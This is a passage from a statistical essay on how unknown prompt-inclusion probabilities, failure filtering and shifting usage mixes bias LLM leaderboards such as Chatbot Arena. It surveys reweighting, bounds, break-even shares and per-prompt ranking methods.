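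These maximums probably overstate the differences. If the 5,800 battles were spread evenly over the three months, each day had about 65, so a model that truly appeared in 20% of battles could easily reach 30% on one day by chance. A company with many models also has more chances of an extreme value. But noise is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Arena confirmed in its reply that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It said it does this regardless of who made them, and that the biggest companies often have several of the best models.

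So the two sides agree that sampling was unequal. Unequal sampling does not bias the comparison between two models if the weights are correct. But it makes the scores of rarely shown models less precise, and it gives the companies behind frequently shown models more user prompts to learn from.

Removing models can do more damage to the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. They simulated 2,000 battles between four models on two tasks, with the first task dominating the first half and the second dominating the rest. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was removed at the halfway point, it ranked lower than if it had stayed, and the other models' ranks changed too.

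The simulation used win rates that differ sharply between tasks, so it is evidence that retirement can distort a ranking, but not that the distortion is usually large. Weighting by pair would not fix the problem, because D's battles would still come mostly from the first task. An analyst could give more weight to D's few battles on the second task, but the result would be much noisier.

### Nobody sets the chance of a prompt

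A prompt enters Arena's rankings only if someone visits the site, types it there and votes on the answers. Nobody assigns a probability to any of these steps. Chiang and colleagues chose not to offer preset prompts on the site, to encourage variety. LMArena wrote in its 2025 policy that it believed an open site would attract people who reflect the wider population of users, but it gave no evidence.

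The operators do not choose the prompts, but their decisions affect which ones arrive. In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of direct chats (ordinary conversations outside battle mode) into battles between two random models, and in May it started counting the votes from these battles. According to the changelog, the new prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena adjusted its statistical model for two biases in these votes, a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as earlier answers in the conversation. The changelog lists no adjustment for the new mix of prompts, so a model that is good at coding could rise in the rankings without any change in its abilities.

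Since July 2025, Arena has also discarded about 10% of votes by limiting how many copies it keeps of the most frequently repeated prompts. This lowers those prompts' inclusion probability. Arena could calculate the reduction from its own counts, but outsiders would need the discarded copies, which Singh and colleagues note are missing from the published data.

### Drawing prompts from a log

A company that runs a chatbot can avoid these problems by sampling its own log at random, because it then knows every inclusion probability, even if it samples some kinds of request at a higher rate.

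Companies already draw such samples to study how people use their products. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) uses a sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai and Claude's developer interface. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) describes a newer system that samples some conversations every day. OpenAI has published usage data from 100,000 anonymised conversations, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). To evaluate models on such a sample, a company would have to run the competing models on the same requests and grade the answers, subject to its privacy rules.

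Outsiders usually see only the published totals. These are enough for post-stratification if the company's categories match the benchmark's, but estimating a density ratio from more detailed features requires the requests themselves. The public logs that contain requests are not random samples. WildChat, for example, holds a million conversations from people who agreed to let their data be used in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Nobody knows how likely a given ChatGPT user was to accept that offer.

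A company's log omits requests that people send to its rivals, so it can provide known sampling probabilities for the company's own service but not for chatbot use in general.

### How other benchmarks choose their prompts

About one in six of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew some items at random, but only from a set of possible tasks that the builders had defined. In one example, the builders took informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and asked models to rewrite them in academic prose. The probability of drawing each passage from that database may be known, but it doesn't measure how often users ask for this kind of help.

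Most benchmarks combine items from several sources. Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of benchmarks included items written by their builders, 42.6% reused items from other benchmarks, 38.2% took items from human exams or other existing material, and 31.2% used items generated by language models. Reuse adds another selection step with an unknown probability. An exam question reaches a benchmark only if an examiner wrote it, someone put it online, and a researcher chose that exam, and none of them recorded how likely each step was.

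A question that an expert wrote for the benchmark has no well-defined inclusion probability, because there was no list of requests to select it from. An analyst can still use the density ratio, but the ratio then depends entirely on which features the analyst records, because there was no actual draw to check it against.

### Selecting the prompts that models fail

Builders often want a benchmark to be difficult for current models, so they keep the items that an existing model gets wrong. The annotators of ANLI, one of the benchmarks that Ailem and colleagues reweighted, wrote statements meant to fool particular models. In Bean and colleagues' review, 46.2% of the benchmarks filtered items by some rule, which could be based on difficulty or on something else, such as an article's date.

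Filtering prompts by failure makes selection depend on the outcome. Suppose an older model solves 700 of a builder's 1,000 coding requests. The builder keeps the 300 failures as the benchmark and tests two new models on it. Model A comes from another company, while model B is a successor to the older model and shares some of its weaknesses.

| | Solved among the 300 the older model failed | Solved among the 700 it had solved | Benchmark score | Score on all 1,000 requests |
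|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 180 | 609 | 60% | 78.9% |
| Model B | 120 | 686 | 40% | 80.6% |

Model A leads Model B by 20 points on the benchmark, but B is slightly better on the original requests. Weighting by topic changes nothing, because every request is about coding and gets the same weight. If the builder filtered writing and factual questions in the same way, each of those strata would have a similar error, and weighting them by their correct deployment shares would only average the errors.

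More detailed features would not help much either. The 300 requests differ from the other 700 in whether the older model failed them, and the benchmark contains none that it solved. Positivity therefore fails within every topic. The builder could have prevented this by keeping and labelling a random sample of the solved requests.

Filtering does less damage when the two new models have little in common with the model used to filter. Both will still score lower than they would on the original requests, but the filter is less likely to favour one over the other. A benchmark filtered using several companies' models is harder to interpret, because each new model may share weaknesses with a different filtering model.

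### Which requests should the weights match?

An evaluator with perfect records of how prompts entered a benchmark would still need to decide which deployment distribution to match. Companies now publish a lot about how people use their chatbots, and the figures differ widely.

The mix of prompts differs between services, most clearly in coding. Vaizle's *OpenAI reveals how people use ChatGPT* reports that coding made up about 4.2% of messages on consumer plans in OpenAI's 2025 study. TechSpot's *OpenAI reveals how people really use ChatGPT* reports that the study analysed 1.5 million conversations. On Claude.ai, tasks associated with computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of conversations in February 2026.

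Part of this difference comes from what the companies count. In its June report, Anthropic classified conversations by what Claude produced, and code and technical work made up only about a sixth of the total in chat and Cowork, its product for general office tasks. The same report suggests that computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage. Someone who asks for an explanation of a database error counts as a computing user by occupation, but the output is an explanation rather than code.

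The choice can decide which model is ahead. In the three-stratum example, model A led by 10 points on coding and trailed by 6 on writing and 2 on factual questions. If non-coding requests are split evenly between writing and factual questions, the models tie when coding makes up 28.6% of all requests, and model A leads when coding's share is higher.

| Requests | What counts as coding | Share | Leader in the example |
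|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT, 2025 (Vaizle) | Messages about coding | 4.2% | B by 3.4 points |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 (Anthropic) | Conversations that produce code or technical work | About 17% | B by 1.7 points |
| Arena votes, April to July 2025 | Prompts about software development or AI | About 30% | A by 0.2 points |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 (Anthropic) | Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations | 35% | A by 0.9 points |

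None of these shares describes all use of AI. OpenAI notes that its current data, which run to September 2026, leave out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, and so probably underrepresent business and technical use. Anthropic reported in March that coding is moving from Claude.ai to its developer interface, where its coding agent, Claude Code, now accounts for much of the traffic. A company choosing a model for its programmers would learn little from the data on either consumer product.

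The unit of counting also matters. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task, so one programming job can count as one session or as dozens of calls. An evaluator could also weight requests by the computing power they use, which would give long tasks more weight. In chat and Cowork, a work conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens (units of text) as the median, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. Weighting by tokens would therefore make the app conversation count at least 15 times as much as the explanation.

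Each of these targets is reasonable for some purpose. An evaluator who wants to know how often users will be satisfied should count requests, while one who pays for computing power may prefer to count tokens. But a leaderboard's designers have to choose one, and saying that it reflects "real-world use" doesn't make clear which they chose.

### Requests that no benchmark contains

Some requests have no chance of entering a benchmark, so they cannot be given a weight. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters. Someone who wanted a 100-page contract summarized could not have submitted the contract in a single prompt, and votes on short documents may not predict which model handles long ones better.

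A benchmark's format can exclude much more. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia, the fastest-growing type of use, makes up 7.8% of messages. A benchmark of text questions covers at most the other 92.2%, however an analyst weights the questions. When people write a blog post or article with Claude in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of messages. A benchmark that scores a single reply contains no examples of a model losing track of an instruction over several rounds.

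Real-world tasks also differ from benchmark items in ways that topic labels miss. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. A fictional scheduling problem and a real one might both be labelled "planning", which would make the overlap look greater than it is. An evaluator can restrict the target to requests that the benchmark covers, but has to compare actual requests with the benchmark's prompts to identify which ones it covers.

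### A moving target

The mix of requests also changes over time. On consumer ChatGPT, the share of use unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in the year to mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Suppose one model is 6 points better than another at work requests and 4 points worse at everything else. It would have led by 0.7 points overall under the earlier mix but trailed by 1 point with 70% of use unrelated to work. An analyst still using the earlier weights a year later would have picked the wrong model.

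Shorter cycles can mislead an evaluator who samples a log over only a few days. In Anthropic's data, personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* describes a larger seasonal effect in an earlier Anthropic report. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because the sampling period overlapped with winter holidays. The share fell by 12 points in countries where students were on a break and by 5 points elsewhere. Anthropic's new system can sample throughout the year, which would let evaluators distinguish holiday effects from long-term trends.

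*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, by Seegmiller and Preum, compares English prompts sent to WildChat between April 2023 and May 2024 across types of user, locations and 12 time periods. It uses MAUVE, which scores the overlap between two collections of text from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (near-identical). Random samples from the whole log scored 0.96. Samples from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different types of user 0.61, and those from different locations 0.05.

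The figure for periods is good evidence that the mix changed within about a year, since the random samples show how little difference chance alone would produce. The figure for locations is harder to interpret. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often send the same template repeatedly, so a few of them could make one city's prompts look very different from another's.

They also tested whether the changes affect performance. They fine-tuned three small open models on prompts from one setting and, separately, on prompts from another, then had GPT-4o compare the two versions' answers to prompts from the second setting. When the settings were different periods, the models trained on the older prompts lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, with the rest tied. When the settings were different types of user or different locations, the models trained on prompts from the first setting lost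 about 88% and won 1–2%.

Those results concern training, so they do not measure how much a leaderboard's order would change. The losses also did not rise with the measured differences between prompts. Prompts differed slightly less between types of user than between periods, yet the losses between types of user were twice as high. One likely reason is that each period's training set was a random sample of the prompts up to some date, so the sets for different periods drew on overlapping parts of the log.

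### When users adapt to the models

Users also adapt to what models can do. Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of prompts and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. Anthropic reports that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. A log from before that change would contain few such tasks, though a buyer in 2026 may care about them most.

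This complicates the comparison of two models, because each may attract different requests. If people give the better model harder work, it can have the lower success rate on its own requests, as in the example of Simpson's paradox. To compare the models fairly, an evaluator has to use the same mix of requests for both, and that mix may not match what users would send to either.

People may also stop sending requests they expect to fail. A log would then contain few of the tasks that current models do badly, so it would be easier than the work people would like to hand over. Filtering a benchmark for failures also selects prompts by outcome, but in the opposite direction. The missing requests don't matter for estimating satisfaction with today's service, but they include the tasks on which a better model would be most useful.

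### Why more votes do not help

A leaderboard with millions of votes seems to have enough data to overcome an uneven selection of prompts. Meng's identity for the error of a sample average explains why it may not. Let f be the share of the population that the sample records, σ the standard deviation of the scores in the population, and ρ the correlation between a unit's score and whether the sample records it. Then

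sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ.

This is the covariance condition with weights of 1 for recorded units and 0 for all others. The error is the covariance between score and recording, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), which gives the formula.

Meng applied the formula to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. The estimated correlation between supporting Trump and reporting a choice was −0.005. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had responded, the square root would be 9.95. With σ close to 0.5, the estimate of Trump's support would be about 2.5 points too low, which is the typical error of a random sample of 400 people.

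With 2.3 million responses, the ordinary margin of error is less than a tenth of a point, so it does not reveal this. Meng showed that, for a given correlation, the error measured in ordinary standard errors grows with the square root of the population. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds the same pattern in a 2024 election poll whose respondents resembled the population on recorded characteristics. The poll's estimates of Trump's vote were within the expected range in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but more than 10 standard deviations off in some of the largest, including California and Texas.

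Vaccine surveys are an even clearer example because their estimates could later be checked against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, by Bradley and colleagues, examines a survey that Facebook users answered about 250,000 times a week. By May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of US adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. By Meng's reasoning, a random sample of about nine people would typically have had a similar error. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people gave reliable estimates.

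The same thing happened in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a survey that had a median of 25,000 responses to one that had 2,700. The larger survey's estimates were 37 points too high on average, even after weighting, and the smaller one's were 14 points too high.

On a leaderboard, for example, suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on coding and 48% of votes on everything else. If 30% of votes are on coding, as on Arena, A wins 51.6% overall. If 4.2% are, as on consumer ChatGPT in 2025, A wins 48.5%. With 100,000 votes between the two models, the leaderboard's 95% interval for A's win rate runs from 51.3% to 51.9%, so A seems certain to be better, even though B is better for ChatGPT's users. For those users, the leaderboard's win rate is off by 3.1 points, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 260 votes.

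The correlation behind that error would be tiny. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and if one day's messages are the population, 100,000 votes give a recorded share f of 0.00004 and a ρ of about 0.0004. This small ρ is not reassuring, because ρ is always tiny when the recorded share is tiny. A bias is easier to judge in percentage points. The leaderboard's users could plausibly differ from the target users by 3 points, given how much the share of coding varies between services.

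Weighting by topic would remove the error in this example, where coding is the only relevant difference. It would not remove error from differences within topics, and collecting another million votes in the same way would not reduce it.

### When bias cancels between two models

Defenders of a leaderboard can reply that a bias common to all models cancels when one score is subtracted from another. This is sometimes true. The error in the gap between two models is the sum, over all kinds of request, of

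(share in the benchmark − share in deployment) × (gap on that kind of request).

The covariance condition implies that the errors cancel if the gap between the two models is the same on every kind of request, or if the over-represented kinds favour neither model on balance. This is most plausible for two versions of one model that differ only in general ability, and less plausible for models trained for different purposes. The gap must also be constant on the leaderboard's scale. If both models solve nearly all easy requests, a benchmark of hard ones will exaggerate the gap between them, even if it ranks them correctly.

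The argument is weaker for votes. A voter compares two answers to the same prompt, so any difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out within each vote. The 3.1-point error in the example with 100,000 votes remains after this cancellation.

Bradley and colleagues found that the large vaccine surveys misjudged not only the level of uptake but also how states ranked and how quickly uptake rose. In response, *Big data, big problems* (2021) argues that Meng's framework accounts only for sampling bias and cannot show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The paper also stresses that the measured correlation can rise without any change in who responds.

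A trend can be unreliable even when the selection stays the same. Suppose 70% of adults are willing to get vaccinated, and they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey, which makes them 82% of respondents. When a fifth of willing people have had a dose, true uptake is 14% and the survey shows 16.5%. When all of them have, the figures are 70% and 82%. The survey shows a rise of 66 points when the true rise was 56. In the same way, a leaderboard with too many coding prompts will overstate the progress of a new generation of models that has improved mainly at coding.

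Developers can also make the bias specific to their own models by training on the leaderboard's prompts. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on three data mixtures, with 0%, 30% and 70% from Arena. They tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with a language model as the judge. The win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, where the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

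Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result does not measure gains on the live leaderboard. That is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but the prompts came from Arena's users, and the three versions differed only in their training data. If one company has far more of these prompts than another, its models are likely to do better on the leaderboard's mix of prompts than on other requests, and subtracting a rival's score will not remove that advantage.

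## What can be concluded when the weights are uncertain?

An analyst who does not know the prompts' inclusion probabilities may still be willing to bound them, for instance by assuming that no request was more than five times as likely as another to enter the benchmark. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means*, showed how to turn such an assumption into a range for the population mean by finding the lowest and highest values the Hájek estimator can take while every probability stays within a stated interval. They applied the method to a sample of needles from a syringe-testing programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

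### Bounds on one model's score

Only the relative weights affect the Hájek estimate, so the bounds depend only on γ, the largest allowed weight divided by the smallest. To find the highest possible score, the analyst gives the largest weight to every prompt that scores above some cut-off and the smallest weight to the rest, then picks the cut-off with the highest result. Swapping the two weights gives the lowest possible score. For a model that gets a share p of the prompts right and the rest wrong,

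highest score = γp ÷ (γp + 1 − p);

lowest score = p ÷ (p + γ(1 − p)).

If a model scores 72% and γ is 2, the population score could be from 56% to 84%. If γ is 9, as in the routine-and-hard example, the range is 22% to 96%.

Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) argue in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* that such ranges are often implausibly wide and that the original method doesn't account for sampling error. They add confidence intervals and narrow the range by requiring the weights to reproduce known facts about the population.

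Deployment shares are facts of this kind. In the three-stratum example, suppose the two models' successes are unrelated within each stratum. If the analyst assumes only that the weights differ by a factor of at most six, the gap could be anything from a 45-point lead for B to a 55-point lead for A. If the analyst also knows each stratum's deployment share and assumes that weights within a stratum differ by a factor of at most 1.5, the range shrinks to between an 11-point lead for B and an 8-point lead for A, so either model could still be ahead.

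*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) narrows the range of possible means by assuming that outcomes in the population have a regular distribution, such as a symmetric one. This assumption helps little when every score is 0 or 1.

*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* instead limits the difference between the average of the sampled units and the average of the others. Since a benchmark contains a tiny part of all requests, a model's 2-point lead is safe if its lead on other requests is within 2 points of its lead on the benchmark. Many people will find this difference easier to argue about than a ratio of weights. However, the paper's method for judging which differences are plausible requires a known sampling design, which most benchmarks lack.

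### How uneven must the weights be to change the order?

The calculation is simpler for an analyst who only wants to know which of two models is ahead. Let a be the number of prompts that only model A gets right, and b the number that only model B gets right, with a larger than b. Only these prompts affect the order. The weights most favourable to B give each of A's a prompts the smallest allowed weight, m, and each of B's b prompts the largest, M. B then leads if

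b × M > a × m, which is the same as M ÷ m > a ÷ b.

So the order can reverse only if the weights may differ by a factor of more than a/b. The table shows the results of this rule for three comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

| Only A right | Only B right | A's lead | Factor needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 90 | 2 points | 1.22 |
| 140 | 60 | 8 points | 2.33 |
| 30 | 10 | 2 points | 3.00 |

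The lead is 2 points in both the first and last comparisons, but the last lead is much harder to overturn because the models' results differ on only 40 prompts. Leaderboards rarely publish a and b, though anyone with the results for each prompt can count them.

Weights that differ by a factor just above a/b can reverse the ranking, but only if every prompt that B alone got right has the higher weight and every prompt that A alone got right has the lower one. Weights that depend only on the kind of request cannot do this. In the three-stratum example with unrelated successes, A alone succeeds on about 224 prompts and B alone on about 180, so freely varying weights would need to differ by a factor of only 1.24. If all prompts in a stratum must have the same weight, the factor rises to 3.75, because A leads by 60 correct answers on the 600 coding prompts and B leads by a total of 16 on the other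 400. The deployment weights in that example, 1/3 and 2, differ by a factor of 6, which is enough to put B ahead.

The counts also contain sampling error. With 110 and 90, the 95% interval for a/b runs from about 0.9 to 1.6.

### The break-even mix

Limits on weights are hard to judge because few people have any sense of how likely a request was to enter a benchmark. But people know something about how they use AI, so an analyst can state the result in terms of that use.

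Let c be the share of coding in a deployment, and divide the rest equally between writing and factual questions. Model A leads by 10 points on coding and trails by 6 on writing and 2 on factual questions, an average deficit of 4 points outside coding. As a proportion, the gap is

0.10c − 0.04(1 − c) = 0.14c − 0.04.

The models tie when coding's share of use, c, is 0.04 ÷ 0.14, or about 29%, the threshold used earlier to compare chatbot services. A leads only if coding's share is higher than that, as it is in the benchmark, at 60%.

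Readers can check the break-even statement against their own coding share, which they can't do with a corrected score. The post-stratified scores of 68.0 and 69.2 assume a coding share of 20%, which readers have to take on trust, and don't help anyone whose share is different. The break-even statement doesn't require the analyst to know any deployment share. A software company and a law firm can both use it, and neither needs an exact count if its coding share is far from 29%. If the share is close to 29%, the choice of model hardly matters for average performance.

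The threshold is an estimate. If the models' successes overlap as much as their scores allow, its 95% interval runs from 17% to 39%. If their successes are unrelated, the interval runs from 0 to about 57%, and the benchmark cannot establish that B is ahead, whatever the share of coding requests. The threshold also depends on the equal split of the non-coding requests. It would be 37.5% if those requests were all about writing and 16.7% if they were all factual questions.

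The same approach can deal with a feature that the benchmark records but the request log does not. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) recommends trying different values for the feature's average in the population and recalculating the weights each time. Difficulty could be such a feature. In the earlier version of the example, A led by 14 points on hard coding prompts and trailed by 2 on easy ones. If coding is 20% of use and a share h of users' coding requests are hard, the overall gap in points is

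0.2 × (14h − 2(1 − h)) − 3.2 = 3.2h − 3.6.

Even if every coding request were hard, B would still lead by 0.4 points. So unless the scores are wrong, B leads regardless of how hard the coding requests are, and only the size of its lead is uncertain.

### Why dropping votes is a different test

In 2025, Huang and colleagues tested another kind of fragility by removing votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing just two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model. The new leader, GPT-4-1106-preview, had been in more comparisons than any other model, so a shortage of votes does not explain the result. The researchers refit the ranking after removing votes, so every reversal they report is real, but their search for influential votes may have missed other reversals. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed the leader on Vision Arena, which compares models on images, and removing 61 of 24,469 changed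 it on Search Arena, which compares models that search the web.

The test identifies the few votes that most support the current ranking. A correction for coverage instead sets weights by type of request, before anyone looks at who won, and usually changes nearly every vote's weight by a moderate amount.

The two tests can give different results about which lead is fragile. In the table above, removing 20 of A's successes would produce a tie whether the counts are 110 and 90 or 30 and 10, because the number of prompts to remove depends on a − b. The weights needed for a reversal depend on a/b, which differs between the two cases.

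In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used a similar method to change the top model by deleting five deliberately chosen votes or reversing three. When they picked the votes at random, similar numbers of changes barely moved the overall ranking. When they required the model that moves up to be ahead by more than the two models' confidence intervals, they needed on average 13 times as many changes.

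### Results by stratum

A leaderboard can publish each model's score on coding, writing and every other stratum without choosing weights, so that readers can combine the scores themselves. They can then calculate the mix at which two models tie, and easily see whether one model leads in every stratum.

The most serious problem with publishing scores by stratum is that developers can learn more about the hidden prompts from them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies developers who submit many models to a hidden test set and use the published scores to decide what to submit next. With one overall score, they learn something new only when a submission beats the record. With many strata, far more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and developers learn a little more about the hidden prompts from each one.

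They prove that when the number of criteria is fixed, the test-set size needed for reliable results grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a threshold proportional to that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

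Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four real benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They submitted thousands of random routers, which send each prompt to one of two models. They then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine these into a final router by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard showed a router's stratum scores only if no earlier router had matched or beaten it on every stratum. In 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks, the final router came first on the reused test but not on fresh data. The rate was 49% when the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score.

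The attacker made 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth. That is far from normal model development, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem affects ordinary developers. The risk is a stronger reason to limit submissions or publish stratum scores less often than to withhold those scores entirely, since a single overall score also produced many false winners.

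### Weights chosen by the reader

The tool that Jung and colleagues built for Arena data also combines the categories, using weights that the reader sets. Readers can open example prompts to check whether a category resembles their own work. Ten people with experience building or evaluating AI systems used the tool while the team interviewed them. The interviews are enough to learn whether people find such a tool helpful, but the study did not test whether they ended up with better models.

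A company that can choose the weights freely can also pick ones that favor its product. In the three-stratum example, A's developer can advertise a "software team" ranking that gives coding 60% of the weight, and B's developer can advertise an "office" ranking that gives it 20%. Both rankings are calculated correctly, and each puts its developer's model first. With more strata, there are more ways to rank first, and random weightings of the Open LLM Leaderboard put 23 different models in first place.

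The freedom to choose weights does less harm when the person choosing them will also use the model. For published rankings, it would be sensible to fix the weights before the scores are known and to name the usage data behind them. Reporting a break-even share beside each ranking would also show how much the result depends on the chosen weights.

Narrow categories are also a problem because each contains few votes. Jung and colleagues divided the prompts into different numbers of clusters, from 100 to 600, and found that the chance that two models' results were too close to separate rose almost in proportion to the number of clusters. A reader who selects only the most relevant clusters may get a ranking that is mostly noise.

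### A leaderboard for each prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, try to avoid this noise by predicting a ranking from the text of the prompt. Their example is SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total.

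Their method replaces the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a Bradley-Terry strength for each of 130 models. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict which answer people would prefer. To rank models for a company, the method has three steps:

1. Predict every model's strength on each prompt in the company's history.
2. Convert the strengths into expected wins and losses between pairs of models.
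3. Fit one ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking to those expected results.

This is superpopulation modelling because it predicts outcomes on the company's deployment prompts instead of reweighting the votes. It requires those prompts but no new votes.

The prompt-specific predictions were much better than those from the overall leaderboard on 41,507 held-out votes. In January 2025, a router that used the prompt-specific predictions to choose a model for each prompt took first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points above the previous leader. Both results show that the predictions contain information about Arena's prompts.

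These predictions are weaker evidence for a company whose requests differ from those sent to Arena. The method will rank models for any text, even a kind of request that Arena users never send, and the ranking may not show that the prediction is unreliable. Frick and colleagues report that the method performs reasonably well on data from outside Arena, but a company should still have people compare answers to a random sample of its own requests before relying on the predictions. The predictions also reflect the preferences of Arena's voters, which may differ from what the company's staff need.

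### Rules for unknown group shares

Other researchers accept that the shares are unknown and look for a choice that does tolerably well whatever they are. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory. A lottery assigns each model a probability of answering a request. A maximal lottery sets these probabilities so that the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any single model.

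Such lotteries can be very sensitive to the mix of users. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two languages, where 80% of each language's users hold each of the following preferences. English users prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish users prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. If 51% of users write in English, model 1 beats both others overall, so the maximal lottery always uses it. If that share falls to 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery uses each of those two about 49.5% of the time and model 2 about 1%.

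The robust lottery instead maximises the worst-case win rate across all the mixes the analyst considers possible. If any mix of the two languages is possible, it uses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. Its worst-case win rate is 40%, compared with 20% for model 1 alone, because model 1 does badly against model 3 among Spanish users. On Arena votes split by prompt language, the ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its probability over four models.

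Choosing among models at random is of little use to a company that wants to buy only one, and users may dislike getting a different model each time. The worst-case guarantee also covers only the groups that the analyst lists. If the real mix of prompts is well inside the range of possibilities, guarding against the worst mix sacrifices performance for unnecessary protection.

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single ranking but try to give every large group a model it likes near the top. Their standard, local stability, requires that for every k, at most 1/k of users prefer any given lower-ranked model to all of the top k. In their example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. The ordinary top three are a, b and c, but 40% of users prefer f to all three, which exceeds the limit of one third for k = 3.

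Their algorithm for choosing a group of k models guarantees a looser limit of about 16/k, which is informative only when k is above 16. They report much better stability than this guarantee in experiments based on Arena data. A ranking that represents every group is not meant to identify the best model for a particular deployment.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* takes a similar approach to difficulty. It assumes that we know the average gap between two models across the difficulty scale, but not where on the scale the gap occurs. An even spread of difficulty is then the only target that retains the full average gap in the worst case, because any other spread gives less weight to some part of the scale, and the gap may lie there. The paper does not claim that an even spread is always best. What counts as even also depends on the scale, since stretching the hard end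 would give hard prompts more weight, much as a different embedding changes inverse-density weights.

### Scores for a few standard settings

Gans proposes a compromise between a single ranking and an unlimited choice of weights. Benchmark publishers would keep the usual average and add deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings, such as consumer chat, office work and coding assistance. These scores would be post-stratified, with weights from usage data. Publishers would also report the results of separate tests for rare but serious failures, and how unevenly a model performs, for instance its score in the weakest tenth of subjects.

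Fixed settings make it much harder to choose weights that favor a particular model, and they would let buyers compare models on the same terms. But someone has to define "office work", and the companies with the best usage data also sell the models. A company could define the setting around the tasks its own users send, which are likely to be tasks its models do well. An average over offices may also describe no particular office. In the three-stratum example, if half of all offices have 10% coding and half have 50%, the average share is 30%. A leads by 0.2 points at that share, but trails by 2.6 points in the first group and leads by 3 in the second.

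Publishing the stratum scores with the standard weights would answer much of this objection, because each office could substitute its own shares. For benchmarks without usage data, Gans suggests reporting how much a model's error rate varies between subjects. High variation means that the weights could matter, but it doesn't show whether they would raise or lower the model's score.

### Recording the probabilities from the start

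All these methods work around the lack of recorded inclusion probabilities. Anyone building a new benchmark can record each prompt's inclusion probability when drawing prompts at random from a request log.

Sites that depend on volunteers cannot do this. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's chatbot arena, acknowledges that the mix of prompts and which users choose to take part both affect the ranking. It calls the positions indicative rather than definitive.

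*Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) shows how little documentation is needed. For each of four benchmarks, it lists the eligible tasks, the number selected, the selection method and the random seed. It drew 60 of RouterBench's 36,497 logged prompts at random, so each prompt had about a 1 in 608 chance of being selected. For two other benchmarks, it took the first tasks from a filtered list, and it states that those results do not generalise to the full benchmarks.

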